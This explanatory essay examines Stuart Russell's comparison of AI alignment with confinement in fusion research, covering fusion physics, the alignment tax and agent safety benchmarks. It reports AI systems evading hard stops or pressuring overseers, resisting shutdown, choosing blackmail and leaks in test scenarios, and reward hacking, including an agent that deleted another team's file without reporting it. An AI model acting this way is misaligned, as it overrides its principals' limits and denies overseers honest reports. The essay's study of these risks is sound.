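# Stuart Russell's comparison of AI alignment with containment in nuclear fusion

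## What Russell said, and where he said it

In November 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that aligning artificial intelligence with human values is part of AI research, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. The comparison is half a sentence at the end of a short contribution to an online debate. He returned to it in a set of lecture slides and in a 2015 interview with the journal *Science*. In his 2019 book on the dangers of AI, he used comparisons with nuclear fission reactors instead.

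Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei. Scientists need to create and control a plasma to achieve fusion (Google DeepMind, 2026). In his 2014 comparison, Russell uses "containment" for what physicists call confinement, which means keeping the fuel hot and dense long enough to react. He is not referring to a containment building, the sealed structure around a fission reactor (a reactor that splits heavy nuclei) that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Value alignment, the other half of the comparison, means making an AI system's objectives match what people want.

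### The Edge conversation

The debate took place on Edge, a website where scientists and writers answer one another's essays. During 2014 Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had publicly warned about AI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. On 14 November Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) distinguished AI as a set of techniques, which he likes and has worked on, from AI as a mythology, the belief that engineers are creating a new kind of being that will outgrow and replace us. He argued that the harm comes from the mythology, which leads to overpromising and then to the collapses in funding known as AI winters. He said it also hides the human work that AI depends on. For example, an automatic translation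 service needs fresh examples from millions of human translators, who receive no payment for them.

Lanier also responded to people who fear that AI will destroy civilisation. He argued that if someone found a way to print cheap assassination drones, it would make little difference whether disaffected teenagers or a program sent them out. He thought the concern should be the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and called focusing on the algorithm instead "a massive misdirection".

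John Brockman, who edits Edge, asked for comments of up to 500 words, and eighteen people sent them, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Lee Smolin. On 18 November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a rebuttal of several of them. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on “The Myth of AI”* quotes Smolin, who saw nothing in the case for worry except a prediction from Moore's law, the long-run growth in the power of computer chips, and Pinker, who thought that the worriers were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. MIRI replied that its case rests on neither. MIRI mentions Russell's reply only in an update at the bottom of the post, so he evidently wrote late, and his text answers the other contributors as much as it answers Lanier,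 whom he never names.

### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

The title of Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", refers to a remark by Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford warned that hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in which the neutrons from one nuclear reaction set off the next. In March 1939, Szilard demonstrated the fission of uranium by neutrons. He recalled going home with little doubt that "the world was headed for grief".

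Brooks had suggested that centuries may pass between an expert calling something impossible and the discovery that proves the expert wrong. Russell argues that it may sometimes take only hours. The story is good evidence that a leading authority can be wrong about what is possible, but weaker evidence about speed, since Szilard had his idea five and a half years before his uranium experiment. Russell does not rely heavily on the story. He writes that none of this proves AI will be the end of the world, and that nobody needs a proof, just a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal.

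He concedes that many of the arguments in circulation fail this test, and mentions blunt applications of Moore's law and the spontaneous emergence of consciousness and evil intent. His complaint is that the other contributors had answered these and ignored the better ones from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The better argument starts from the ability to make high-quality decisions. Quality here has a technical sense. A utility function assigns a score to every outcome, and a decision is good to the extent that the expected score of its results is high. A human designer, presumably, supplies the function. Two difficulties follow:

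1. The function may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it with whatever task it has.

The first difficulty alone would give us a faulty machine, and people correct faulty machines all the time. Correction might be harder here because of the second difficulty.

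Russell adds a mathematical argument to show why a small omission in the objective can matter a great deal. If *n* variables describe the state of the world and the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*, a system that optimises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose, for example, that there are ten units of some resource to divide between *x*, which counts towards the objective, and *y*, which does not. The best solution is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, because the objective gives *y* no weight, so any gain in *x*, however slight, justifies any loss in *y*. If people care about *y*, they lose all of it. Russell is right to say "often", because where *y* does not compete with *x* the optimiser has no reason to change it. He compares the general predicament to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly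 what you ask for, not what you want".

This also bears on Lanier's point about actuators. Russell writes that a highly capable decision maker with an internet connection has access to the world's information, billions of screens and most of our infrastructure, and could have an irreversible effect on humanity. If that is right, the actuators are already in place, and the remaining concerns are the quality of the decisions and their goals.

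The rest of Russell's reply is about AI research, where the mainstream goal has been better decisions, whatever the utility function, with billions of dollars a year behind it. The danger he describes would therefore result from the field achieving its goal. He proposes changing that goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He thinks regulating basic research would be infeasible and, given the potential benefits, misdirected.

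Russell explained that phrase a few months later in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He called it deliberately provocative, since proof and human values seem not to go together. He hoped for a proof that a machine had grasped most of what people value, so that it could not do very much harm even if some values remained unclear to it. One route he favoured was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches behaviour and tries to work out what score the behaviour serves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives the score and looks for behaviour that raises it. For example, a domestic robot that sees its owner get out of bed, grind coffee, steam milk and then look happy should infer that the owner values coffee in the morning.

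The fusion comparison comes just before the end. Russell first says that even fairly unintelligent systems will need aligned values to work among people. He then says there is cause for optimism if we understand the alignment problem as intrinsic to AI, "much as containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research". In the last sentence, he answers Szilard by saying that the world need not be headed for grief.

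In the original essay, the comparison makes a modest point about where a problem belongs and who should work on it. Russell does not discuss how fusion researchers contain a plasma or whether the technical difficulties are alike. He also does not explain why the essay opens with fission, in Szilard's laboratory, and closes with fusion.

### Later versions

In the slides for his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell uses the comparison to answer a specific objection. The slides are undated but quote a 2014 article, so they date from that year or later. Near the end, he lists four responses he expects from an audience. He answers the first, "It'll never happen", with Rutherford and Szilard again. The second is that it is too late to stop AI. Against the third, that nobody can control research, he cites the 1975 Asilomar workshop, where biologists restricted their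 own experiments with recombinant DNA. To the fourth, "You're just Luddites!!", he replies that the goal is to let AI research continue by ensuring that its outcomes are beneficial, and that solving this problem should be intrinsic to the field, "just as containment is a part of fusion research". He adds that this is common sense, not the ethics of AI.

In the Edge reply Russell wrote that alignment *is* an intrinsic part of AI, and in the slides that it *should be*. The second version is easier to defend, since he ends the same slides by calling for "a fundamental change in the way the field defines itself", which would hardly be necessary if AI researchers already saw alignment as fusion researchers see containment. In the slides Russell also lists fission, along with synthetic biology, as a technology that people might misuse, and he distinguishes that danger from the danger of a machine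 with the wrong objective.

The *Quanta* interview took place at a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2015, where Russell, who had studied physics at Oxford, was lecturing on the future of AI. The published text, which the magazine condensed, does not mention fusion. Fusion did come up that July in *Science*, whose interview with him, *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), followed a United Nations meeting in Geneva where he had spoken about autonomous weapons. Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* gives the fullest account of his nuclear remarks in the *Science* interview. Russell recalled that the first attraction of nuclear technology was an inexhaustible supply of energy, and he saw "a reasonable analogy" between unlimited energy and unlimited intelligence, both of which, he said, seem wonderful until one thinks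 of the risks.

He also wanted universities to train AI students to regard human values and objectives as fusion researchers regard containment. Sophos News reports this in paraphrase, so not much should be inferred from the exact wording. Russell's Edge reply had described only the attitude that the field ought to have, while this proposes a way to produce it, by educating people who have not yet entered the field. The analogy between energy and intelligence is a separate claim about what the two technologies offer, and someone could accept it and still doubt that alignment is like containment.

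### From fusion to fission

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) refers to nuclear physics throughout. The first chapter retells the story of Rutherford and Szilard, this time to show that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy. Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", returns to the charge of Luddism. Russell had answered it in his slides with a comparison to fusion, but here he uses fission, writing that one might as well accuse nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out the need to control the fission reaction. On the next page he does use the word containment, saying that a discussion of "containment failure in nuclear plants" is not an attempt to ban nuclear physics research but a suggestion to put more effort into solving the containment problem. He says people should take warnings about badly designed AI in the same spirit.

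These are fission plants, and the containment that fails in them is a barrier against the release of radioactive material. The difference matters to the argument because a fission plant can produce power for years with poor safety, whereas a fusion plant that cannot confine its fuel has no power to sell. It is unconfirmed whether the fusion comparison appears anywhere in *Human Compatible*, whose index has entries for the nuclear industry and nuclear physics but none for fusion or containment.

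Russell also draws on fission, which has a record of accidents that fusion lacks. In the same chapter he argues that the disasters at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power. He writes that since 1990 the world has commissioned new plants at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. He thinks his own field is at a disadvantage because nuclear physicists did not have to write books explaining that a critical mass of enriched uranium is dangerous. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown it. According to the NZ Herald, he fears that AI may need a tragedy on the scale of Chernobyl before people see the importance of control.

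Russell also refers to fission, not fusion, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article he adapted from the book for a magazine of the engineers' association IEEE. He repeats the line about the fission reaction and asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

The *Science* interview is Russell's latest firmly dated use of the fusion comparison, and no use by him in 2025 or 2026 is confirmed. His underlying complaint has not changed much. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch describes a more recent session, "How Not to Destroy the World with AI", in which Russell pointed to the unprecedented investment going into superhuman capability and not into human control.

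### Who repeated it

Other people have taken up Russell's argument more readily than his comparison. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the central passage of the Edge reply, with the two difficulties and the *n* variables, to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. The excerpt ends before Russell proposes changing the field's goal, so it omits the fusion comparison. That is reasonable for a page about the risk, since the comparison is part of the remedy. Sophos News did pass the comparison on to readers interested in computer security, but under a headline about nuclear weapons, which is close to the opposite of what Russell used fusion to convey.

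The closest recent parallel again comes from fission. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) notes that the designers of the first reactors were mainly trying to get any energy out of fission, and that engineers then added safety devices to control the designs' inherent weaknesses. After disasters showed that this was not enough, they turned to reactors that are safe by design. The paper recommends the same course for AI. Developers now usually align a language model after pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns from a large amount of text. The paper proposes aligning it from the very start of that stage. This is close to Russell's view that alignment is part of building AI, but the paper reaches it by a different argument, since early fission reactors did produce energy before anyone had made them safe by design.

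## How confinement works, and how far alignment resembles it

A fusion plant can't produce power to sell unless it confines its fuel, so researchers could never have postponed work on confinement. How well this supports Russell's comparison depends on what confinement does in a reactor and whether alignment does anything similar for AI.

### Why fusion fuel has to be confined

Atomic nuclei repel one another because they are positively charged. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*, two nuclei fuse only if they get close enough for the attractive nuclear force to outweigh the repulsion. They must move very fast to get that close, so the fuel must be very hot. *Fusion Energy via Magnetic Confinement*, by Chou, Jhaveri and colleagues, puts the temperature at roughly 200 million degrees Celsius, compared with 15 million in the core of the Sun, where gravity holds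 the fuel together.

The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron has no charge, so it escapes the plasma, carrying about four fifths of the energy. A power station would collect this energy as heat. The helium nucleus is charged and stays in the plasma, where its fifth of the energy helps to keep the remaining fuel hot. Confinement therefore has to keep enough heat in the fuel for the reaction to continue, while the energy that people want to use gets out.

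No ordinary vessel can confine a fusion plasma, because particles that touch a wall lose their heat to it. This contact usually harms the plasma more than the wall. In ITER, an international experimental reactor under construction in the south of France, the fuel will weigh a few grams and have about a millionth the density of air, according to ITER's *FAQs*.

Magnetic confinement works because charged particles follow magnetic field lines. Engineers bend the field into a ring, so that the lines have no ends where particles could escape, and add a second field that twists the lines into spirals. In a tokamak, the most developed design and the one ITER uses, part of the twist comes from a strong electric current through the plasma. A stellarator gets the twist from external coils with complicated shapes. It is harder to design and build, but its plasma is more stable because it does not need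 the current.

Inertial confinement does not require a magnetic field. Lasers or particle beams strike a pellet of fuel a few millimetres across. The outer layer explodes outwards, which drives the rest inwards and can compress it to a thousand times its liquid density. The fuel burns for less than a microsecond, held together only by its own inertia, before it flies apart.

### The triple product

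In 1955 the physicist J. D. Lawson worked out what a useful fusion reactor would need. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) reviews his calculation and extends it to plasmas that leak heat. It describes the fuel by its density *n* (nuclei per cubic metre), its temperature *T* and its energy confinement time *τ*, which is the time in which the plasma loses as much heat as it contains.

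Suppose that a plasma is to stay hot with no heating from outside, a condition that physicists call ignition. The heat from the helium nuclei then has to make up for everything the plasma loses. In each cubic metre:

- The helium nuclei supply *n*²*RE*/4, where *R* measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature and *E* is the energy of one helium nucleus.
- The plasma radiates away *Cn*²√*T*, where *C* is a constant.
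- Heat leaks out at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*.

Setting the supply equal to the two losses and rearranging gives

*nTτ* = 3*T*² / (*RE*/4 − *C*√*T*).

The left-hand side is the triple product. The right-hand side depends only on temperature, and Wurzel and Hsu find its lowest value for deuterium and tritium at 14 keV, where it is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. (Physicists measure the temperature of a plasma in kiloelectronvolts, and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.)

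A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV, or about 174 million degrees, has a density times temperature of 1.5 × 10²¹, so it needs an energy confinement time of 2 seconds to reach a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹. Breakeven, where the fusion power equals the heating power that the fuel absorbs, requires a triple product of only 4.6 × 10²⁰, or a confinement time of about 0.3 seconds. These figures assume pure fuel at a uniform temperature, and a real reactor has to do somewhat better. Energy confinement time measures how slowly heat escapes, and the burn can last much longer. ITER's designers are aiming for burns of 400 to 600 seconds.

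Density and confinement time can make up for each other. Doubling the density halves the time needed, which is why inertial confinement can work in less than a microsecond. But neither can make up for too low a temperature. Below 4.3 keV, a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates more heat than its helium nuclei supply, so it could not ignite even if it lost no heat in any other way.

After decades of research, the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light in December 2022. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) report in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that the facility had raised the ratio to 4.13 by April 2025. The ratio excludes the electricity the lasers consume. According to ITER, no magnetic device has yet reached breakeven, a ratio of 1. The European tokamak JET set the record of 0.67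 in the 1990s.

This history supports Russell's description of containment as intrinsic to fusion research. Wurzel and Hsu write that the problems of producing, heating and controlling a stable plasma led to the discipline of plasma physics, which has dominated fusion research ever since. Fusion researchers needed no persuading to take confinement seriously, because poor confinement gave them less energy.

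### What confinement protects

Magnetic confinement also provides protection, mostly to the machine, but that is its secondary purpose. The main radiological concern for the public is tritium, which ITER contains with a separate set of what its engineers call confinement barriers. These include the vacuum vessel and special barriers in the areas where staff handle tritium. Engineers who cared only about power would still need the magnetic field, but they could leave out much of the protection against leaks.

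In his Edge reply, Russell seems to treat alignment both as protection against an irreversible effect on humanity and as something that fairly unintelligent machines will need in order to work among people. Only the second claim makes alignment like plasma confinement, and fusion physics can't be used to check it, because its truth depends on how AI systems behave. In AI, "containment" now often means restricting a system's access to the world, for example by keeping it off the internet, but Russell did not use the word in that sense.

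### When confinement fails

A tokamak plasma can become unstable if its current, pressure or density rises too high for the magnetic field. It may then suddenly lose confinement, which is called a disruption. The plasma cools within seconds and the reaction stops. The reaction cannot run away because the vessel holds only enough fuel for a few seconds of burning.

A disruption can still damage the machine. It heats the wall, strains the vessel and the magnets, and sometimes produces a beam of very fast electrons that can penetrate several millimetres into the components it hits. *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks* (2025) estimates that in ITER these electrons might gain up to a few hundred megajoules, roughly the energy in ten litres of petrol. ITER's engineers expect disruptions in about a tenth of the pulses and have designed the vessel to withstand about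 3,000 of them at full performance. They do not think disruptions threaten the vessel's integrity.

Russell fears a different kind of failure. Sophos News quotes him as calling value misalignment the fundamental risk. A misaligned system, in his sense, can make decisions that serve the wrong objective well without malfunctioning, and it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

The mathematics differs too. The triple product multiplies density, temperature and confinement time, so without confinement it is zero, however hot and dense the fuel. A bad objective does not reduce an AI system's capability in this way. In Russell's example of the neglected variables, a weak optimiser might leave some of what people care about untouched because it fails to find the best solution, while a better optimiser would sacrifice all of it. More capability therefore makes the same mistake in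 the objective more harmful. This follows from the physics and from Russell's own argument, and it is a strong objection to reading the comparison as a claim that the two problems are technically alike.

Whether a failure can be repaired also affects how researchers can learn. ITER's operators will probably provoke disruptions deliberately in the first years, at low current and low energy, to find the limits of stability before they raise the power. AI developers can similarly test weaker systems first. But if ITER's operators misjudge a limit, the worst result is a damaged component and a long repair, whereas Russell is concerned with mistakes that nobody would have a chance to repair.

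### A plasma has no objectives

Fusion researchers cannot predict everything a plasma will do, but according to ITER, disruptions happen only when the plasma exceeds well-defined limits. Sensors and algorithms will estimate whether a disruption is coming, and the sensors' presence will not change how the plasma behaves. If a disruption is coming, an automatic system will fire shattered frozen pellets into the plasma within 10 milliseconds to spread the energy out.

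An AI system might try to get around its controls. When readers discussed Russell's reply online, one asked why programmers could not build in hard stops, where a system must pause and ask for instructions. Another answered that a system aware of the stops could try to avoid triggering them, or could pressure people into giving the instruction it wanted. Engineers working with such a system cannot simply map the limits once and stay inside them.

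How much this difference matters depends on whether AI systems pursue objectives in this way. In his 2014 argument, Russell assumes that a designer supplies the objective. Language models fit that description less well, because they learn to predict the next word of a text. In a 2023 podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell argued that they probably acquire goals anyway, because they learn to imitate people, who write and speak in pursuit of goals. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept urging a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife after he had asked to talk about baseball and rakes. Russell thought a goal was the natural explanation but allowed that there could be others, and one strange conversation is weak evidence that language models have goals.

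### What counts as aligned

Fusion researchers know what they are trying to achieve and can measure how close they are, though the triple product alone can mislead them. Wurzel and Hsu describe an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories whose triple product passed 10²¹, apparently enough for breakeven, although at 2.6 keV the fuel was far too cool for that. They also point out that the tokamak with the record triple product is not the one with the record energy gain. But the triple product is only a convenient summary of progress. Everyone agrees that a reactor should give out more energy than it takes in, and an experiment can show whether it does.

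Alignment has no comparable target. In 2017 an essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that AI researchers had not settled what they meant by values. The essay criticizes value alignment in general and does not mention fusion. When the author asked people in the field whose values they had in mind, they usually answered "the user's values", whereas Russell had written of the human race's values. A user's values in this sense are only preferences, and serving them faithfully may harm other people. An assistant sent to the pharmacy should pay for the medicine and wait its turn, even if stealing it would be quicker. An assistant that learned to satisfy a misanthrope's preferences would be far worse. The author concludes that someone has to choose whose preferences count, and that the choice is moral and political.

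One reader commented under the essay that real people, except extreme narcissists, care about the well-being of others, so a good model of one person's preferences would already account for effects on the community. This probably resolves the pharmacy example, but it does not resolve the case of the misanthrope or of two decent people who want incompatible things.

Russell answers a related criticism in a passage from *Human Compatible* that appears in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*. He says the most common misunderstanding of his work is that he wants to install "a single, idealized value system" of his own design in machines. He attributes this partly to the word "value", which has a technical meaning in economics and AI as well as its everyday moral one. This is a fair reply to people who ask what gives Russell the right to choose machines' values. But it does not provide a measure of success,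 because a machine that learns what billions of people want still needs some way to weigh their wants against each other.

In the online discussion of Russell's reply, one participant attacked the phrase "provably aligned" more directly. He argued that people's values are not provably aligned even with those of other people, and that no proof could exist because "human being" has no mathematical definition. He added that no machine can match everyone's values where they diverge. Someone replied that a machine could serve a combination of everyone's values reasonably well unless the conflicts were dramatic. The participants also disagreed about whether people have utility functions at all. One asked what function would describe an addict who phones his dealer knowing that he will feel worse the next day.

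These objections count against a proof that a machine shares the values of humanity as a whole. They are weaker against the more modest hope Russell described to *Quanta*, which was to prove that a machine has grasped most of what people value. But that proof would also need a way to measure "most", and he did not offer one.

Part of the alignment problem may be easier to define. Another participant imagined a company whose trading program rewrites its own code, and which wants a proof that the new version still aims to make a profit. The goal is given, and the only question is whether the system keeps it. That looks much more like confinement, where engineers know what they want the plasma to do and have to keep it doing that. But the proof wouldn't show whether the goal was a good one, a question that doesn't arise for a plasma.

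### The hydrogen bomb and the fission reactor

The hydrogen bomb is the best example in support of Russell's comparison. It uses a fission explosion to compress and heat fusion fuel, which burns in the instant before the bomb blows itself apart. This releases an enormous amount of fusion energy without lasting confinement. Fusion researchers therefore need lasting confinement only to get energy that a power station can use.

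The comparison is much stronger if the research problem is usable energy. A powerful AI system with the wrong objective resembles the bomb because it is very capable, but nobody can use it for the purpose they intended. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell similarly said that building AI more capable than people, without knowing how to keep control of it, would be like failing to keep nuclear reactions inside the reactor and deciding to generate energy with "uncontained explosions" instead. He did not specify fission or fusion, but the comparison applies to both.

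The hydrogen bomb also weakens the comparison as a reason for optimism. The United States tested its first one in 1952, and the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than its lasers delivered came seventy years later. Governments wanted these bombs and built thousands of them in the meantime. If AI followed the same course, developers could have very powerful systems long before aligned ones, and some developers might be content with that.

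Fission is a better comparison than fusion if alignment is mainly a matter of safety. A fission reactor's control rods absorb neutrons to control the chain reaction. Operators need them both to run the reactor steadily and to shut it down, so the rods are partly a requirement for producing useful power, whereas the containment building is there only for protection. The failure of a fission reactor is also more like the kind of failure that worries Russell. ITER contrasts the few grams of fuel reacting in its own machine with the tons in a fission reactor. Fission fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so operators have to keep cooling it, which they could not do at Fukushima.

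This may be why Russell used fission as his example when discussing responsibility. In the 2023 interview, he said nobody would accept a nuclear plant operator's excuse that it was difficult to stop the plant exploding. Yet the reactors at Chernobyl supplied electricity for years without a full containment building before one of them exploded.

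## Whether useful AI depends on alignment

Russell's comparison suggests that AI will bring no lasting benefit without alignment, just as a fusion reactor produces no power without confinement. He never states this premise in full, but he comes closest in his IEEE article, where he writes that "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits".

The premise that useful AI depends on alignment can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, an unaligned AI system does not work, so it is of no use to anyone. On the weak reading, it works, perhaps very well, but the harm it does eventually cancels the benefit. Plasma confinement fits the strong reading, but the evidence Russell gives for the premise, the history of nuclear power, fits the weak one. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland later announced plans to do so. The plants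 in those countries worked, but their benefits ended largely because of fear of accidents.

If the strong reading is true, even developers who care only about profit have to solve alignment before they have a product, but if only the weak reading is true, they can sell the product before solving it.

### The robot and the cat

Russell's best example for the strong reading is a household robot. In his interview with Quanta Magazine, he imagines the robot putting the cat in the oven because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. The robot can cook, but it doesn't understand what a cat means to a family, which is obvious to any person. Russell thought that one or two incidents like this would stop people buying such robots, so he saw "a huge economic incentive to get it right". The robot does not have to be very intelligent to make this mistake, which illustrates his claim in the 2014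 Edge reply that even fairly unintelligent systems need aligned values. In another set of slides, Russell answers the suggestion that people and AI will simply work in teams by saying that "value misalignment precludes teamwork".

Russell makes a more general argument in a second essay for Edge, where he distinguishes being better at making decisions from making better decisions. AI researchers usually treat the objective as coming from outside the system. When a machine does something foolish, they say its decisions were excellent and the objective was wrong. Russell asks why this isn't the machine's fault, since we would blame a person who behaved that way.

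If knowing what is desirable is part of competence, a misaligned machine is incompetent by definition. But this makes the strong reading trivially true. Russell's example in the same essay is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and he supposes that it may invent incredible technologies while turning all available matter into paper clips. Its decisions are stupid by human standards, but people would worry about it because it is very good at achieving its goal.

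The economic incentive also has limits, because buyers can be relied on to punish only misalignment that they notice and suffer from themselves. The cat's owners know what happened and which product did it, and they can refuse to buy another. In his IEEE article, Russell also mentions social media algorithms that learned to increase clicks by manipulating people's preferences, with what he calls disastrous consequences for democratic systems. These algorithms gave the companies what they had asked for, and much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the objective.

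### Capability without the right goals

Russell also accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is hard to reconcile with the strong reading. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car that will drive to any address its passenger gives it. Making it a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. He adds that the thesis is a given for engineers who work within the "standard model", his name for building machines that pursue a fixed objective supplied by people, because their learning algorithms accept any reward signal.

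Rodney Brooks disagrees. He thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the program may well understand those problems. If its goals omit something people value, it can know it is destroying that thing and have no reason to stop.

If Russell is right, an AI system can be highly capable and badly misaligned, so the strong reading is false. The weak reading can still be true, because a system has to be capable before it can do enough harm to outweigh its benefits. It can also be true of a technology that is plainly useful today. If each year carried a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that permanently ended the benefits, they would last 50 years on average, however large they were.

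But the thesis only concerns what is possible in principle. The methods developers actually use might still produce nothing of much value until someone aligns the result, and whether that is so is an empirical question.

### What human feedback added

The best evidence for that more limited claim is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study. GPT-3, the company's earlier language model, had learned to continue a text, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI's researchers trained further models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers. People preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

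These users therefore valued a modest amount of alignment more than a hundredfold increase in size, which is roughly what one would expect from Russell's comparison. However, the study measured which answers people preferred, and GPT-3 was not useless without the extra training. The alignment was also limited, because a model that follows instructions better is more useful to whoever gives them, including someone who wants to hurt a third person. Developers therefore add training that teaches models to refuse some requests, and researchers more often find that this kind of training makes models less useful.

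They call this cost the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, before and after safety training. If a model answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly before the training and 68 per cent after it, the tax is two percentage points. A negative tax would mean that the training had made the model more capable.

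Research from 2026 suggests that the alignment tax is real but often small. *SafeSteer* (2026) notes that aligning language models often degrades their general abilities, and tries to prevent this by changing the model's behaviour only at the words that matter for safety. With just 100 harmful examples as training data, the method did well on seven safety benchmarks and lost very little on five benchmarks of general capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns, which had a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper also counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of the tax, since developers are less likely to adopt a technique that complicates their work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews research on such trade-offs and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

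A small positive alignment tax is some evidence against the strong reading, which implies a large negative one. It isn't decisive, because general tests mostly measure whether a model can answer a question, and InstructGPT's advantage was in giving people what they wanted. The results are still good news for Russell, because a developer has less to gain from leaving alignment out if it reduces performance only slightly.

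### Whether capable models are safer

The strong reading would be more plausible if capable models generally turned out to be safe. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. They showed that the two can rise together, so a developer may appear to have made progress on safety after merely building a more capable model.

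A follow-up by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the answer depends on what a benchmark tests. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining two tests of knowledge. They compared how different measures ranked the models, using a correlation that is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

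- More knowledgeable models completed more of 40 simulated retail tasks (+0.60, with 20 models).
- Models that did better on one of the knowledge tests were also better at telling safe from unsafe behaviour in records of what agents had done (+0.71, with 20 models).
- More knowledgeable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44, with 21 models).

In this sample, more knowledgeable models tended to recognise unsafe behaviour better but behave less safely in the fictional scenarios. That fits the orthogonality thesis, since more capability did not reliably bring better conduct, but the sample is small. Wang and colleagues treat their analyses as exploratory, and elsewhere in the study a correlation of −0.64 among seven models disappeared when they looked at 18.

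Their results also include a model that may have been safe because it was weak. The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The safest of 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that answered only 30 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. It may have refused the harmful tasks or tried and failed, and the score does not distinguish the two. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on the science questions and completed far more of the harmful tasks.

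*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern across separately developed tests, in which agents recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. It also notes preliminary reports that more capable models misbehave more. Safety may not even be a single quantity that could rise or fall with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that tests of the same capability rank models in similar orders, while tests of refusal or of bias often do not. The paper doesn't attribute this to flaws in the tests, because safety may have many dimensions.

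### Systems that cheat and still sell

The clearest current evidence against the strong reading comes from tests of how often AI agents cheat. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring rule without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

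| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest figures come from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), but not nearly wide enough to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

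People use all of these systems, even a model that cheats in more than half of such runs, so misalignment does not necessarily stop AI from working. A fusion reactor that lost its plasma that often would have no customers. Part of the reason for the difference must be that many AI tasks offer no opportunity to cheat, or that users check the result, which can make a cheap and fast model worth having. Some users may also fail to notice the cheating, in which case they won't press developers to fix it.

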